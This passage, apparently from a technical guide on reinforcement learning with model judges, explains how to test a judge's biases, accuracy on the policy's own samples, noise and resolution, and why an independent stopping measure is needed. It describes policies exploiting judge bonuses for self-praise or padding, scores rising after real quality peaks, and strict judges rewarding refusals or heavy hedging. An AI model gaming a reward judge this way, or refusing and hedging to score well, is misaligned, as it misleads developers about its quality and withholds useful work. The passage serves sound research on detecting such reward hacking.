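| Accuracy on the policy's own samples | Judges accurate only on other models' responses taught badly | That repeating the test during training gives warning in time |
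| Resolution within a prompt | Low reward variance slowed learning; finer ratings often helped | Any particular limit on the share of ties |
| Planned pressure | Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than reinforcement learning | Switching from a judge like A to one like B as pressure rises |
| Independent stopping measure | The training judge's score can keep rising after quality peaks | How often a developer can consult the measure before it loses its value |

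To check the direction of a judge's errors, a developer can take ordinary responses, add a feature suspected of affecting the score, such as self-praise or padding, change nothing else, and score both versions. One edited pair would reveal judge A's bonus, because A has no noise. With B's noise, about 60 pairs would be enough to rule out a bonus as large as A's. The developer should also score a refusal and a heavily hedged answer. If either scores higher than an honest attempt usually does, training with a strict judge can do as much harm as training with a lenient one.

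A judge's accuracy should be tested on the training prompts, with several responses to each from the policy itself, labelled by people or a reference judge. The evidence for this check is mixed. Wen and colleagues found that responses from the model under training did not consistently predict the outcome better than other models' responses. For PPO, the model's own responses gave a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original benchmark, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, they did worse than the benchmark. The judges in this study did not have the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found so damaging, which may be why the source of the responses mattered less.

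The same samples show the judge's resolution. The developer can count ties and also score each response twice. If two scores for the same response differ as much as scores for different responses, most of the apparent resolution is noise. More calls or samples can then help, but more decimal places can't.

Planned pressure includes how far the policy may move and how many responses the judge will score. Noise does the most harm in a short run, and bias does the most in a long one. In the access-control experiments, 1,200 explanations were too few to average out moderate noise. A developer who picks the best of 16 drafts should therefore prefer A, while one who plans a long run should prefer B or remove A's bonus.

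A short pilot run with each candidate judge tests all of this at once, but it can favor the wrong judge. Razin and colleagues' imperfect judges looked best early on, before their disadvantages appeared. Both the pilot and the full run need a measure independent of the judge, the full run because someone has to decide when to stop it. The measure must use enough examples to show a decline. On Wang's 200 held-out problems, the standard error was more than 3 points, so a real fall of 2 points could easily have gone unnoticed.
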